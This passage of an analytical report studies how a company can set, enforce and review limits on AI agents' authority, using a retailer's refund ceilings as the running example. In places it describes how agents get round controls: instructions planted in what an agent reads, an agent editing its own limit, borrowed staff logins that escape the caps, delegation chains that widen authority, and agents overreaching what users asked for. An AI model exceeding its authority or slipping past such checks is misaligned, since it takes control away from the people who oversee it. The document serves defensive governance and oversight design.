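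### A $900 refund during a recall

Suppose the retailer recalls a $900 heater that can overheat. It has sold 400 of them and wants to refund customers quickly. The returns-chat agent can't pay these refunds, because $900 is above every layer's limit. Staff could approve all 400 by hand, which would need no exception but would take longer. The council decides that the speed is worth the risk, since the price is fixed and the software can check each claim against a list of orders. It records this exception:

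| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Approved by | The AI governance council, with the agreement of customer service and the project team |
| Owner | The head of returns, who reviews the payments each week and answers for mistakes |
| Reason | A safety recall, with more claims than staff can handle promptly |
| Scope | The returns-chat agent, the 400 listed orders, one refund per order, to the original card |
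| Limits | Execute, $900 per refund, $45,000 a day and $360,000 in total |
| Expiry | After 30 days or the 400th refund, whichever comes first |

The exception needs its own budget because the domain's agents may normally pay out only $5,000 a day. That covers five heaters, so the recall would take at least 80 days and leave almost nothing for other refunds. With a separate budget of $45,000 a day, the agent can refund 50 heaters daily and finish in eight days if the claims arrive quickly enough.

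The exception's narrow scope matters as much as its amount. If the council had raised all three limits to $900 for a month, the agent could have paid $900 for any return. Under the exception, staff still handle a $250 claim for a lamp or a claim for a heater that isn't on the list. The damage sub-agent keeps its $50 limit because the exception doesn't name it.

When the exception expires, the software should restore the usual limits automatically. If customers haven't yet claimed for 30 of the orders, a renewal needs to cover only those 30, up to a total of $27,000, because copying the original form would authorise far more than the remaining work requires.

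### When exceptions become normal

People often renew an exception because renewing it is easier than deciding what should replace it. The heater exception might develop like this:

| Month | Reason for the request | What the exception covers |
|---|---|---|
| March | The heater recall | 400 listed orders |
| April | Some customers haven't claimed | The same 400 orders |
| May | The retailer recalls a second product | Any recalled product |
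| July | Staff have a backlog of returns | Any recalled or faulty product |
| August to December | None, beyond the previous approval | Any recalled or faulty product |

By July, the agent can pay $900 for one of the most common reasons for returns, although the enterprise ceiling is still $500. The council approved every step, so nobody broke the no-widening rule, and each exception still expires after 30 days. But the retailer has in effect raised its ceiling for a large share of refunds without discussing whether it should.

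Software can produce a similar drift beneath a ceiling. Zhang and Zhang point out that evidence which once justified an increase doesn't disappear, so a system may keep proposing the highest authority it has ever justified. They suggest removing any authority an agent hasn't used for a set time. This reduces the agent's usual exposure but not the worst case, because the agent can earn the authority back in the same way. It also wouldn't end the retailer's exception, because the agent uses it every day.

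The council could instead allow one renewal, limited to unfinished cases, and treat any further request as a proposal to change the ceiling. It would then have to compare $900 with the original $500 rather than with last month's exception. It should also check how many days the exception was in force over the past year and how many refunds relied on it. If the agent could pay up to $900 on 300 of those days, the published ceiling of $500 was misleading for most of the year.

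If large refunds for faulty products have become routine, the council can add a separate limit for them to the enterprise ceiling and keep the limit for other refunds at $500. Customer service and the project team would then set their own limits beneath that ceiling.

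## Where the rule is hard to enforce

A lowered ceiling or an expired exception has no effect until software enforces it by blocking an action. The retailer can enter correct limits at every layer and still have an agent that pays more than they allow. This can happen if nothing checks the payment, if the check can't identify the agent, or if the people the check should restrain can edit it.

### An instruction is not a limit

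Suppose the returns-chat team relies only on a line in its agent's instructions, "never refund more than $200". The model reads this line together with the customer's message, the order history and anything else it has looked up, and all of that text can influence its next request. It will probably follow the instruction nearly every time. But Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, observes that anyone who can influence an agent's inputs can steer its interpretation, and that this is easier than manipulating a human colleague. A clerk who is unsure about a refund will often ask someone. The retailer can't count on the agent to do the same because, as Dykstra adds, current AI systems write with much the same fluency whether or not they have good grounds.

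An enforcement point avoids this problem because it doesn't interpret the conversation. It compares the amount in the request with $200, and a persuasive message can't change the result. How much it protects depends on where it runs:

| Where the $200 check runs | What could still pay more than $200 |
|---|---|
| Nowhere; the limit is in the agent's instructions | The agent itself |
| In the settings of the program that runs the agent | Any other program with the same credential |
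| In a gateway in front of the refund service | Any program that can reach the service without the gateway |
| In the refund service | Only a different payment system |

The settings files of coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex belong in the second row. They control what those programs do on a developer's machine, but a separate script with the same key never reads them. The PocketOS token had the same weakness.

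A check inside the refund service covers the most programs but is the hardest to add. The retailer's staff probably use the same service under different rules, so the service needs a way to distinguish an agent's request from a person's.

Some consequential actions contain nothing that a simple check can measure. If the returns-chat agent could send its own emails, an enforcement point could check the recipient and the number of messages, but it couldn't reliably detect a friendly sentence that promises the customer $400. A second model could screen the emails, but the limit would then again depend on how a model interprets text, so the retailer keeps replies at Propose.

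### Turning a sentence into permissions

The council's ceiling on refunds is already a number, but many ceilings start as sentences, such as "no autonomous access-control changes", which is close to an example in *The Autonomy Gradient*. No enforcement point can apply that sentence until someone decides which operations in which systems change access, and what makes a change autonomous.

The retailer might begin with a list of operations to remove from its agents' credentials:

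| System | Operations to remove |
|---|---|
| Staff directory | Creating accounts, changing groups or roles |
| Cloud platform | Editing policies, attaching roles, issuing keys |
| Order database | Granting or revoking a user's permissions |
| Shared documents | Changing who can open a file or folder |
| Policy store | Editing any layer's ceiling |

This blocks every access change, although the council banned only autonomous ones. The staff directory checks the agent's credential, which doesn't show whether a manager has approved a request. To allow approved changes, the retailer can let the agent write a request and show the exact change to a manager. If the manager agrees, a separate service with its own credential makes the change.

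Software can check that nobody puts the forbidden operations back. AWS describes a workflow that runs whenever a developer proposes a change to a policy file and fails any policy that contains a listed critical action, such as stopping or deleting an audit trail. The retailer could use the same kind of check for the operations in its table.

The list still misses actions that change permissions indirectly. If the staff directory grants access by department, an HR agent that corrects the department field in an employee's record also changes what that employee can open, even though the agent only has permission to edit records. A coding agent can also change access by editing a configuration file that another system later uses to set permissions.

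Other cases depend on what the council meant. Password resets are typical at Execute, and a reset changes nobody's official permissions. But if the agent sends the new password to the wrong person, that person gains access to everything the account can reach. The ceiling's wording could also ban too much. When the returns-chat agent starts its damage sub-agent and passes on a $50 limit, it gives another agent access to the refund service without a person's approval, which the ceiling forbids if read literally. The council probably wants to allow this, because the sub-agent receives less authority than its parent holds, so the written rule needs an exception for such grants.

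Buiting's University of Groningen thesis, *Governing Delegated Authority in Agentic AI* (2026), proposes a useful way to handle such gaps. Its design includes a register of actions that no agent may take, whatever its technical ability, and requires people to report any prohibition they can't reliably enforce. If the company can't observe and control an action, it should narrow what it delegates instead of relying on the prohibition. Under this approach, the retailer would remove the HR agent's permission to edit the department field until it can check those edits before they take effect.

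### An identity for each agent

The refund service can apply the returns-chat limit only if it can identify which agent sent the request. Suppose returns chat, which has a $200 limit, shares a login with another customer-service project, which has a $300 limit. If the service applies $300 to that login, the returns-chat agent can issue refunds up to $100 above its limit. If it applies $200, the other agent loses authority that its managers approved.

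An agent that signs in with an employee's login causes a larger failure. The retailer's caps don't apply to staff, so the agent escapes every cap without anyone changing a setting. Nudge Security's data, discussed earlier, suggest that agents built inside sales and project-tracking software often use employee logins. Cancelling the login would stop the agent but also lock out the employee.

Dykstra explains that this matters more for software than for people because a company can question or discipline a colleague who approves something, and the law attaches duties to that person. An agent's approval makes nobody responsible unless the company has arranged for someone to be. If the agent uses a borrowed login, the payment is recorded under the name of someone who may not have known about it.

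Each agent therefore needs its own credential, which the policy store links to a project and so to a set of ceilings. A name in the request isn't enough, because any program can send a name. The damage sub-agent needs a separate identity from its parent because its limit is different. Forty copies of the returns-chat agent could share one identity for enforcing the $200 limit, although separate session numbers would make it easier to trace a mistake to the copy that made it.

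When several people share an agent, the enforcement point must also identify which user the agent is serving, or a trainee could read whatever a supervisor can. The retailer can avoid this by recording both the agent and the user, and allowing only what both may do.

### Agents that nobody registered

Individual identities help only with agents that have them. An employee may build an agent inside a sales application without telling anyone, or a supplier may add one to software the retailer already uses. Neither agent belongs to a project, so neither has a project limit.

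The rule is especially hard to enforce on a supplier's agent because the agent runs on the supplier's computers. Suppose a retailer gives a delivery company a credential to read customers' addresses and file compensation claims. The delivery company later replaces the ordinary program that uses the credential with an AI agent. The requests look the same, so the retailer can't detect the change. The retailer can't put an enforcement point inside the supplier's system, but it can narrow the credential, check each claim when it arrives and require the supplier by contract to announce such changes.

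Starting with the systems that agents use is probably a better way to find unregistered ones than asking employees what they have built. If 14 credentials have called the refund service in the past 90 days and the register accounts for 12 of them, someone has to investigate the other two. This check won't reveal an agent that uses an employee's login, but refunds issued at unusual hours, such as four in the morning, might.

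The refund service could also reject any credential that isn't in the register. An unregistered agent would then stop working, and its owner would have a reason to come forward. The retailer should first spend a few weeks logging the credentials the service would reject, since one of the unexplained ones may belong to an old program that pays legitimate refunds.

Companies with established governance can still lack this kind of overview. Buiting chose to study the IT services company CGI partly because its AI governance was relatively mature. CGI had councils, risk tools and a steering committee, but it didn't yet have a company-wide view of the governance status of each agent deployment.

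### Who can edit the limits

The retailer has to keep agents out of the policy store and also protect whatever feeds it. Suppose the returns-chat threshold is stored alongside the project's code, which engineers maintain with a coding agent. The agent might change the $200 figure during an unrelated clean-up, and a reviewer with dozens of changes to approve might miss it. Dykstra warns that agents already produce code and configuration faster than ordinary review can handle. Storing limits separately, and letting only the owner of each ceiling approve changes to it, makes this mistake much harder to miss.

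The people who maintain the checks also gain power. Shariff (2026), in *The Authority Resolution Framework*, argues that AI agents move organisational power towards whoever controls their objectives and permissions, rather than removing it. An engineer who maintains the refund check may have no authority to approve a $5 refund, yet could remove the limit on every refund. The retailer can reduce this risk by requiring a second person to approve changes to the check and by storing the record of changes where the engineer can't edit it.

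A complete ban on access changes is impractical for some agents. One of Dykstra's running examples is a security agent that detects suspicious activity and changes firewall or identity policy. If it had to wait for approval at night, an intruder would have more time to act. The retailer could let such an agent remove access but never add it. A person would restore access after a false alarm, because restoring it widens what someone can do.

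An agent that may remove any access could lock out the staff who supervise it or disconnect the enforcement point, which would leave other agents unchecked or unable to work. The agent must therefore be unable to change the accounts that those staff and the enforcement point use.

### Comparing a proposed policy with the one above it

Once people have written limits in a language with an exact meaning, software can test whether one policy is narrower than another. Cedar is an open-source language of this kind. The returns-chat team's current limit might look like this:

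```
permit(principal, action == Action::"payRefund", resource)
when { context.amount <= 200 };
```

Suppose the team proposes a new condition, which allows refunds of up to $250 and any amount when the reason is a recall:

```
when { context.amount <= 250 || context.reason == "recall" };
```

A tester might try ordinary refunds of $180, $240 and $320. The new policy would allow the first two and refuse the third, which is consistent with the domain's $300 ceiling. But it would also allow a $900 refund for a recalled heater, which none of those tests covers.

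AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* presents tools that consider every possible request instead of a sample. They translate both policies into logical formulas and pass them to a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. To test the no-widening rule, the solver looks for a request *x* such that

new policy allows *x*, and ceiling denies *x*

If it proves that no such request exists, the new policy is within the ceiling. Here the $900 recall refund satisfies both conditions, so the proposal fails.

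The comparison tool returns one of four results: equivalent, more permissive, less permissive or incomparable. The result depends on which policy the retailer uses as the reference.

| Proposed project policy | Compared with the current $200 limit | Compared with the domain's $300 ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $150 | Less permissive | Less permissive |
| Up to $250 | More permissive | Less permissive |
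| Up to $350 | More permissive | More permissive |
| Up to $250, or any amount for a recall | More permissive | Incomparable |

The no-widening rule requires the last column to read "less permissive" or "equivalent". The middle column shows growth beneath the ceiling, such as the returns-chat agent's gradual rise from $50 to $200. A retailer that wants to control both growth beneath the ceiling and widening beyond it needs both comparisons. Cedar's command-line tool can also check directly whether one set of policies implies another, which is the test for the last column.

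AWS offers a similar check for permissions on its own cloud platform. According to AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks*, an administrator who edits a policy can check whether the new version grants access that the existing one doesn't, and the console highlights the statement responsible. The check can also use a separate AWS policy as the reference, so a company could compare each project's policy with an enterprise one. AWS charges for each check for new access.

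Automatic comparison can also catch a policy that has become too strict. In the Cedar example, a developer splits one policy for a photo-sharing application into three shorter ones. The new version looks equivalent to the original, but the comparison shows that it allows less, because a rule that blocks access to private files now applies to their owners too.

AWS has used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that its translation of policies into formulas is correct. If the analysis confirms a property, the property holds for every possible request. If it reports a violation, at least one request violates the property. These guarantees cover the policies as written, but not whether the refund service consults them or whether the reason given for a refund is true. If the agent itself fills in the `reason` field, the wrong customer can still get a refund under a correctly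 analysed recall rule.

### The 1976 undecidability result

Cedar's tools compare two fixed policies. But in many systems, people and programs can pass rights to one another, and a company may want to know what rights an agent could eventually obtain.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, studied this question with an *access matrix*, which has a row for each subject, such as a user or a program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. A fixed set of commands can change the matrix. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. A right *leaks* when a command enters it in a cell that didn't contain it. A starting matrix is *safe* for a right if no sequence of commands can leak that right.

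Suppose the retailer's agents can use three commands:

1. An agent that can pay refunds may give that right to an agent it manages.
2. An agent that manages another may share the management with a third agent.
3. An agent may use any right held by an agent it manages.

Permissions that might each look reasonable to the person who approved them can together give an agent authority that nobody intended. For example, a returns chat agent could give its damage sub-agent the right to pay refunds, then share management of the sub-agent with a marketing agent. The marketing agent could then pay refunds through the sub-agent.

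A person can find this path by hand, but Harrison and colleagues proved that no program can tell, for every system, whether such a path exists. Their proof builds a protection system that imitates a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that can run any program. Each cell of the machine's memory becomes a subject, and rights record what the cell contains and what the machine is doing. The commands reproduce the machine's steps and create a new subject whenever it needs more memory. One right appears only if the machine reaches its final state. A program that could always detect leaks could therefore determine whether any program will reach its final state, which mathematicians already knew to be impossible.

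Harrison and colleagues stress that the result doesn't rule out proving that a particular system is safe. It means designers have to work with individual systems or restricted classes of them.

They also identified two restricted classes of system for which a program can always find the answer. In the first, each command makes only one change. This is too restrictive for most real systems, because creating a file and recording its owner takes two changes. In the second, commands can't create anything, and the time needed to find the answer probably grows exponentially with the size of the matrix.

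Thirty years later, Tripunitara and Li (2006), in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found two errors in the paper. The main result still holds, and so does the result for single-change commands, whose proof they corrected. They also questioned the definition of a leak. Under the original definition, taking a right from an agent and giving it back counts as a leak, because the right was missing immediately before the last step. They suggested comparing each later matrix with the starting one instead, which is closer to what a company usually wants to know. Whether a leak can occur is still undecidable in general under that definition.

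More useful exceptions came from restricting how systems pass on rights and create new subjects. The textbook chapter *Foundational Results* describes a 1976 system by Jones, Lipton and Snyder in which a program can settle the question in time proportional to the system's size. In *The Schematic Protection Model*, Sandhu analysed "acyclic attenuating schemes", in which a chain of creations can't lead back to an earlier type of subject, except that a subject may create another of its own type if the new one gets no more authority than its creator. Sandhu (1991) showed that several well-known security models fit within the cases his model can analyse efficiently. The title of Sandhu (1992), *Undecidability of Safety for the Schematic Protection Model with Cyclic Creates*, indicates that the question becomes undecidable again when creation can run in unrestricted cycles.

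This gives the retailer another reason to limit delegation. If returns chat can create a damage sub-agent but the sub-agent can't create anything, creation never runs in a cycle. To guarantee an efficient analysis, the retailer's other rules would also have to fit the model. Sandhu (1992), in *The Typed Access Matrix Model*, notes that most policies of practical interest fall into the undecidable cases of the 1976 model, so a company shouldn't assume that its existing rules are easy to analyse.

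The refund ceiling can be verified without this kind of search. If every limit starts at $500 or less, and every command that sets one stores the smaller of the requested amount and $500, no sequence of commands can raise a limit above $500. Examining each command once is therefore enough, provided that the ceiling stays fixed and every payment goes through the check.

The retailer therefore has a simple proof that no agent can exceed the enterprise ceiling, but it may have no general way to determine which agents could eventually reach it. If a marketing agent must never pay refunds, the domain's rules should prohibit that directly instead of relying on there being no path through other agents.

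### Formal authority and who really decides

A company can enforce its documented limits perfectly and still misdescribe how it makes decisions. Shariff describes a hypothetical consumer-goods company where country managers may approve discounts of up to 10% of the list price. A regional director must approve larger ones, and finance must also agree to any above 25%.

In the example, the company recently promoted a new regional director, but sales staff still take difficult cases to the previous one, who has moved to a post with no authority over prices. The pricing software still lists the previous director too, so an AI agent that relies on it would block the new director, whom the policy authorises. People often approve urgent discounts by email and complete the official record afterwards, so the record doesn't show who decided or when.

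Sales calculates discounts from the list price, while finance uses the invoice price after existing reductions. On a product with a list price of $100 and an invoice price of $80, a further $9 off is 9% of the list price but 11.25% of the invoice price. An agent that uses finance's figure would send the director a discount that the country manager is allowed to approve.

Staff can often work around such contradictions because they know whom to call, but an agent usually has only the version in the system it is connected to. Shariff proposes measuring the gap by comparing decision logs with emails, studying who communicates with whom, and interviewing staff. Business, technical and governance representatives would each have to confirm the result. Shariff hasn't tested the method in a company, so the proposal doesn't show how large or common these gaps are.

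After measuring a gap, the company would also have to decide which side should change. If the former director makes better decisions, the company could give that person formal authority. If staff are avoiding the new director's stricter judgement, the agent should follow the written policy. Either way, someone should correct the pricing software before an agent starts using it.

Interviewees in Buiting's small study at CGI described a broad set of principles and risk tools that many colleagues didn't know about or use. The tools helped people assess a system's risk but didn't determine what the system could do by itself, so those decisions were often left to technical design and local judgement. Review was also weaker after deployment, when teams added functions one at a time. One participant described the human overseer as "not really in the loop, but rather standing outside watching the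 loop".

In Buiting's proposed architecture, people explicitly define the outer boundary of what they could delegate, choose what to authorise within it, decide how to monitor and enforce that choice, and review it when something changes. In the review, they distinguish changes that stay within the agent's authority, such as clearer wording in its replies, from changes that extend it, such as a new tool. A versioned record preserves each decision and its reasons.

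Six CGI consultants answered a questionnaire about the problem, scoring each item from 1 to 5. On average, they rated their familiarity with agentic AI at 4.8, but the readiness of current processes to govern it at only 2.7. Clarity about who would be accountable for an unapproved decision scored 2.8, and internal sharing of governance knowledge scored 2.2. Three consultants then discussed a shortened version of the architecture. They recognised the problem but doubted that the organisation was ready to run such a system.

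Buiting also looked for nine functions needed to support the architecture. Six existed in part, including company-wide policy and the engineering and operation of agents. The three closest to an individual agent were absent. Nobody was responsible for specifying the agent's authority, monitoring whether it stayed within that authority, or approving the authority as a separate decision. CGI had people with suitable skills and related roles, but it hadn't given any of them these responsibilities.

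The study covers one company, and Buiting didn't test the full architecture on a working system, so it can't show whether the architecture would prevent mistakes. It does suggest a modest test for the retailer, which is to name who sets the returns-chat agent's limits, who checks that the agent stays within them and who approved them. Better policy software won't identify these people if the retailer can't.

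## Whether a lower ceiling is always safer

The no-widening rule lets every layer tighten its limits freely. This makes sense if a lower limit never does more harm than a higher one. But when an agent can't act, a person or another program does the work, or nobody does, and any of these can be worse than letting the agent act.

### Capping a biased delegate

Economists have a standard model of this choice, which *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) traces to Bengt Holmström's 1977 work. A principal needs someone to choose a number, such as the size of a refund. A delegate knows the right number but prefers a higher one. In the version that *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) analyses, the principal can't promise payments that depend on the choice and can only restrict which numbers the delegate may choose.

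In the simplest case, the right action *θ* is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If the delegate chooses *y*, the principal loses (*y* − *θ*)². The delegate prefers *θ* + *b*, where *b* is the bias.

A delegate with full freedom always chooses *θ* + *b*, so the loss is *b*². A principal who doesn't delegate does best by always choosing ½, for an expected loss of 1/12. Under a cap *c*, the delegate chooses *θ* + *b* when the cap allows it and *c* otherwise. The expected loss is then

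*L*(*c*) = *b*²(*c* − *b*) + ∫ (*c* − *θ*)² d*θ*, with *θ* running from *c* − *b* to 1

= *b*²*c* − 2*b*³/3 + (1 − *c*)³/3

The slope of this curve is *b*² − (1 − *c*)², which is zero at *c* = 1 − *b*. For any bias between 0 and ½, this cap minimises the expected loss, reducing it to *b*² − 4*b*³/3.

With *b* = 0.25, the best cap is 0.75. If the right refund lies between $0 and $400, the best cap is $300 for an agent that prefers to pay $100 too much.

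| Arrangement | In dollars | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation, always 0.5 | Always $200 | 0.083 |
| Full freedom | No cap | 0.0625 |
| Cap at 0.75 | $300 | 0.042 |
| Cap at 0.5 | $200 | 0.0625 |
| Cap at 0.4 | $160 | 0.087 |

The right cap cuts the loss by a third compared with full freedom. A $200 cap eliminates the whole benefit. A $160 cap is worse than not delegating, because the agent still overpays small claims and now badly underpays large ones.

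Alonso and Matouschek show that an unbroken range of options is best when the delegate's preferences are close enough to the principal's. Otherwise, the best set can have gaps. According to Ball and Gao, earlier work found that the principal should sometimes allow only two options when the delegate's bias changes sharply with the circumstances.

### What the model leaves out

An AI agent doesn't have one constant, known bias. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. It may be overeager and go beyond what the user wanted, which is the closest of the four to the bias in the economists' model. It may make an honest mistake, whereas the delegate in the standard model always knows the right answer. Someone may have planted instructions in a file it reads, in which case its preferences become the attacker's. Or the model may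 pursue a goal of its own, which Anthropic says it doesn't currently see in practice.

One reason to set the cap lower than 1 − *b* is that an attacker who controls the agent will take the most the cap allows. Another is that overpaying a refund by $100 is no worse in the model than underpaying it by $100, whereas in practice the retailer can top up an underpayment the next day but may never recover an overpayment.

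Another difference is that the retailer sends requests above the limit to a member of staff, whereas in the model the delegate pays the capped amount and the customer gets too little. If staff never made mistakes and their time cost nothing, the retailer's best limit would be $0. The right limit therefore depends largely on how good the human review is.

Finally, the model has one principal, while the retailer has three layers. Suppose each layer guessed the best cap independently and was equally likely to be $50 too high or $50 too low. The lowest of the three guesses would be too low seven times out of eight. The upper layers can avoid this by setting their caps at the most they could tolerate and leaving the best figure to the project. They should take care not to set the ceiling too low, because a project can choose a threshold below it but not above it.

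### When more approvals mean worse review

Suppose the retailer cuts the returns-chat limit from $200 to $50. Staff used to spend 80 minutes a day approving 20 large refunds, and now have to approve 200 large and smaller refunds in the same time. Four of the large requests and four of the smaller ones are wrong.

| Limit | Time per request | Share of mistakes that staff catch | Large mistakes paid | Smaller mistakes paid |
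|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 4 minutes | 3 in 4 | 1 | 4 |
| $50 | 24 seconds | 1 in 4 | 3 | 3 |

The lower limit prevents one small mistake and lets through two more large ones. These numbers are invented, but *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by modelling a reviewer who tires. In that model, the safest policy sends the reviewer only some of the agent's actions. The paper did not test this on people.

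Subbarayalu describes a compliance team that approves 40 of an agent's messages a day. Over six months, its average review time falls from 4 minutes to 22 seconds, which would cut the daily work from 160 minutes to under 15. She gives no source and names no company, so this is an illustration. Practice also makes reviewers faster, so review time alone can't prove that they stopped reading. She suggests also tracking how often people later reverse an action.

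#### How people respond to prompts

Better evidence comes from coding agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in the company's earlier post. Most commands are harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, which suggests that they read plans more closely than individual requests or find more in them to dispute.

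Anthropic tested attention directly by having a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers didn't know that it measured their approvals. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

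Anthropic tested the same commands in auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions, and auto mode blocked 89% of them. The company was testing its own product, and the testers may have been less careful than developers at work because they had no real files to lose. Still, developers would have to be much more careful than the testers for the testers' 5% catch rate to be reassuring.

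Frequent prompts can also lead people to switch them off. Many users who started with a default of being asked about everything ended up granting very wide authority. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic says that 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed programs such as Python, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began in the mode that skips permission prompts.

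*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to judge the action. Some reports involved both. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they don't show how risky automatic approval is in ordinary use.

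Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that experienced users approve more automatically and interrupt more often. Full automatic approval rose from about 20% of sessions among users with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% among those with around 750. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but people who dislike working this way may have stopped using the product. The interruption rate also doesn't show how many harmful actions users caught.

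The retailer should therefore be cautious about raising a limit just because staff approve nearly everything. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

#### Evidence that prompts can help

Fewer prompts don't always produce better decisions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group reviewed every action. Another reviewed only the actions that a model had flagged, which included all seven that went too far. The last group wrote four rules in advance, choosing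 "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

| Arrangement | Average prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Decide only what a model flags | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Write standing rules | 10.9 | 39.6% |

People who saw only flagged actions did no better than people who saw everything. The group with standing rules did worst, mainly because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that came up. All three groups reported a high sense of control, so asking reviewers whether they feel in control won't reveal the problem.

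The study took about 11 minutes, which is too short to produce the fatigue that Anthropic measured after 50 prompts. Some people may also have wanted the extra actions, since most participants approved a call to the airport that nobody had asked for. Yan recruited more people for the standing-rules group after the first random assignment. It seems reasonable to conclude that a few approvals can work well and that long runs of them often don't, but the retailer can't learn from either study how many refunds its staff can review properly.

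#### Limits without prompts

The evidence about fatigue is a reason to avoid asking too often, but a weaker reason to avoid ceilings, because software can enforce a ceiling by refusing an action without asking anybody. The retailer could refuse all refunds on gift cards and save its staff's attention for cases where their judgement matters. It could also group related requests into one plan, which people seem to examine more closely than separate requests.

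*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes rotating reviewers between tasks, choosing people who can evaluate the agent's work, and keeping reviewers separate from those who benefit when the work is approved. At the retailer, a manager whose bonus depends on clearing the backlog shouldn't approve refunds.

Replacing people with a second model saves human attention but brings back the problem of relying on a model to interpret the request. In Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real cases of overeager behaviour, its classifier missed 17%. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. A classifier beneath a fixed ceiling seems sensible for routine work, because the ceiling limits the damage when the classifier is wrong.

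### Staff who go around the limit

A limit can also push work to tools that the company doesn't control. Gartner's Shiva Varma, quoted in IT-Online, says that over-restricting simple agents "drives shadow development", meaning employees build their own agents without approval.

Many employees use AI against their employer's rules. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study of 48,000 people in which 44% admitted to it and 61% had avoided revealing when they used AI. But these figures don't show that strict limits were the cause, because some employees may have broken rules they didn't know about. Fortune (2026) reports that 34% of workers didn't know which tools their employer had approved, and only 21% had ever received a warning about AI policy.

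Surveys about bans address the question more directly. Accounting Today's *People say they'd use AI even if it was banned* covers a survey of 1,017 American desk workers, in which 28.3% said they would keep using AI after a ban and another 14.5% said they might. In the survey covered by Help Net Security's *Turns out the C-suite loves shadow AI* (2026), nearly a third gave a similar answer, even if they could face discipline. That survey also found that 65% of decision-makers used unapproved tools, compared with 31% of other employees, so the people who write the limits may be among those most likely to ignore them. The answers about bans are hypothetical, which makes them weaker evidence than observed behaviour.

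KESQ's *Workers are quietly using unapproved AI tools at work* (2026) reports an analysis by Vanta, a security compliance company, of data from more than 15,000 businesses. At the average customer, employees reinstalled revoked tools more than 100 times in 30 days. Removing a tool therefore often doesn't end its use, though this figure doesn't show how many people were responsible or how much they would have used the tools without the restriction.

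Only one of these sources compares companies with different policies. In Section's *Why shadow AI is probably happening in your company*, 43% of knowledge workers at companies that banned AI used it regularly, compared with 64% at companies that had no stated policy. If the bans caused the whole difference, they stopped about a third of regular use and left the rest hidden. The bans may have caused only part of it, because banks and hospitals, for example, may ban AI more often and also have less use for it. Section sells AI training, so it has an interest in finding that bans fail.

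A ban can harm some employees more than others. In *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), an interview study of blind and low-vision software professionals, participants described having to choose between using AI secretly and working more slowly than their colleagues. Three used it on a personal laptop instead of the company's.

Most of this evidence concerns access to AI tools, which differs from a cap on refunds. An employee can open a chatbot on a personal laptop but can't pay the retailer's customers from it. If the refund service rejects unregistered credentials, the more likely workaround is to give the agent a staff login, which would put it outside every limit. The retailer can reduce the temptation by providing an approved agent that is good enough to use and by answering exception requests before the team gives up on the process. After lowering a limit,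 it should also check whether work has disappeared. If the returns-chat agent pays half as many refunds and the staff queue hasn't grown, someone may have found another way to issue them.

### What the centre doesn't know

A central ceiling can be wrong for a particular project because the people who set it don't know the work. TechRadar's *Keeping control as AI agents gain autonomy*, an opinion piece by an executive at the invoicing company Basware, uses invoices as an example. A legitimate invoice looks different in Germany than in France, and a change to a supplier's details may be routine or the start of a fraud.

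In the economists' model, a lower cap can increase the expected loss. Suppose the retailer sets a $300 cap for agents that favour paying $100 too much, and applies it to a project whose agent favours paying only $20 too much, a bias of 0.05 on the 0 to 1 scale. That agent's expected loss would be 0.0025 with no cap and 0.0070 under the $300 cap, nearly three times as much. The best cap for that agent would be $380. In practice, staff would handle requests above $300, so the loss would come more from staff time and customer delays than from underpaid refunds.

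Strict limits may also discourage people from learning. Aghion and Tirole, in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, argue that giving someone more real control over decisions promotes initiative but reduces the principal's control. Ball and Gao study a delegate who must make an effort to find out which action is right, and who has little reason to do so if the answer can hardly change the decision. The principal may therefore do best by forbidding the action the delegate would prefer without investigating, which leaves a gap in the permitted range, or occasionally by allowing an action that both consider too high.

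This applies better to the people who set the limits than to software, which doesn't obviously work harder in return for more discretion. If the returns-chat team can never go above $200, it has little reason to find out which $250 claims are honest.

The retailer need not abandon central ceilings. Local teams have their own biases, such as wanting to clear a backlog before a holiday, and they don't bear all the losses when an attacker takes over an agent. But a project that often reaches its ceiling should be able to send its evidence to the council, because otherwise the no-widening rule keeps the council's mistaken limits in place along with its good ones.

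### When the agent has a duty to act

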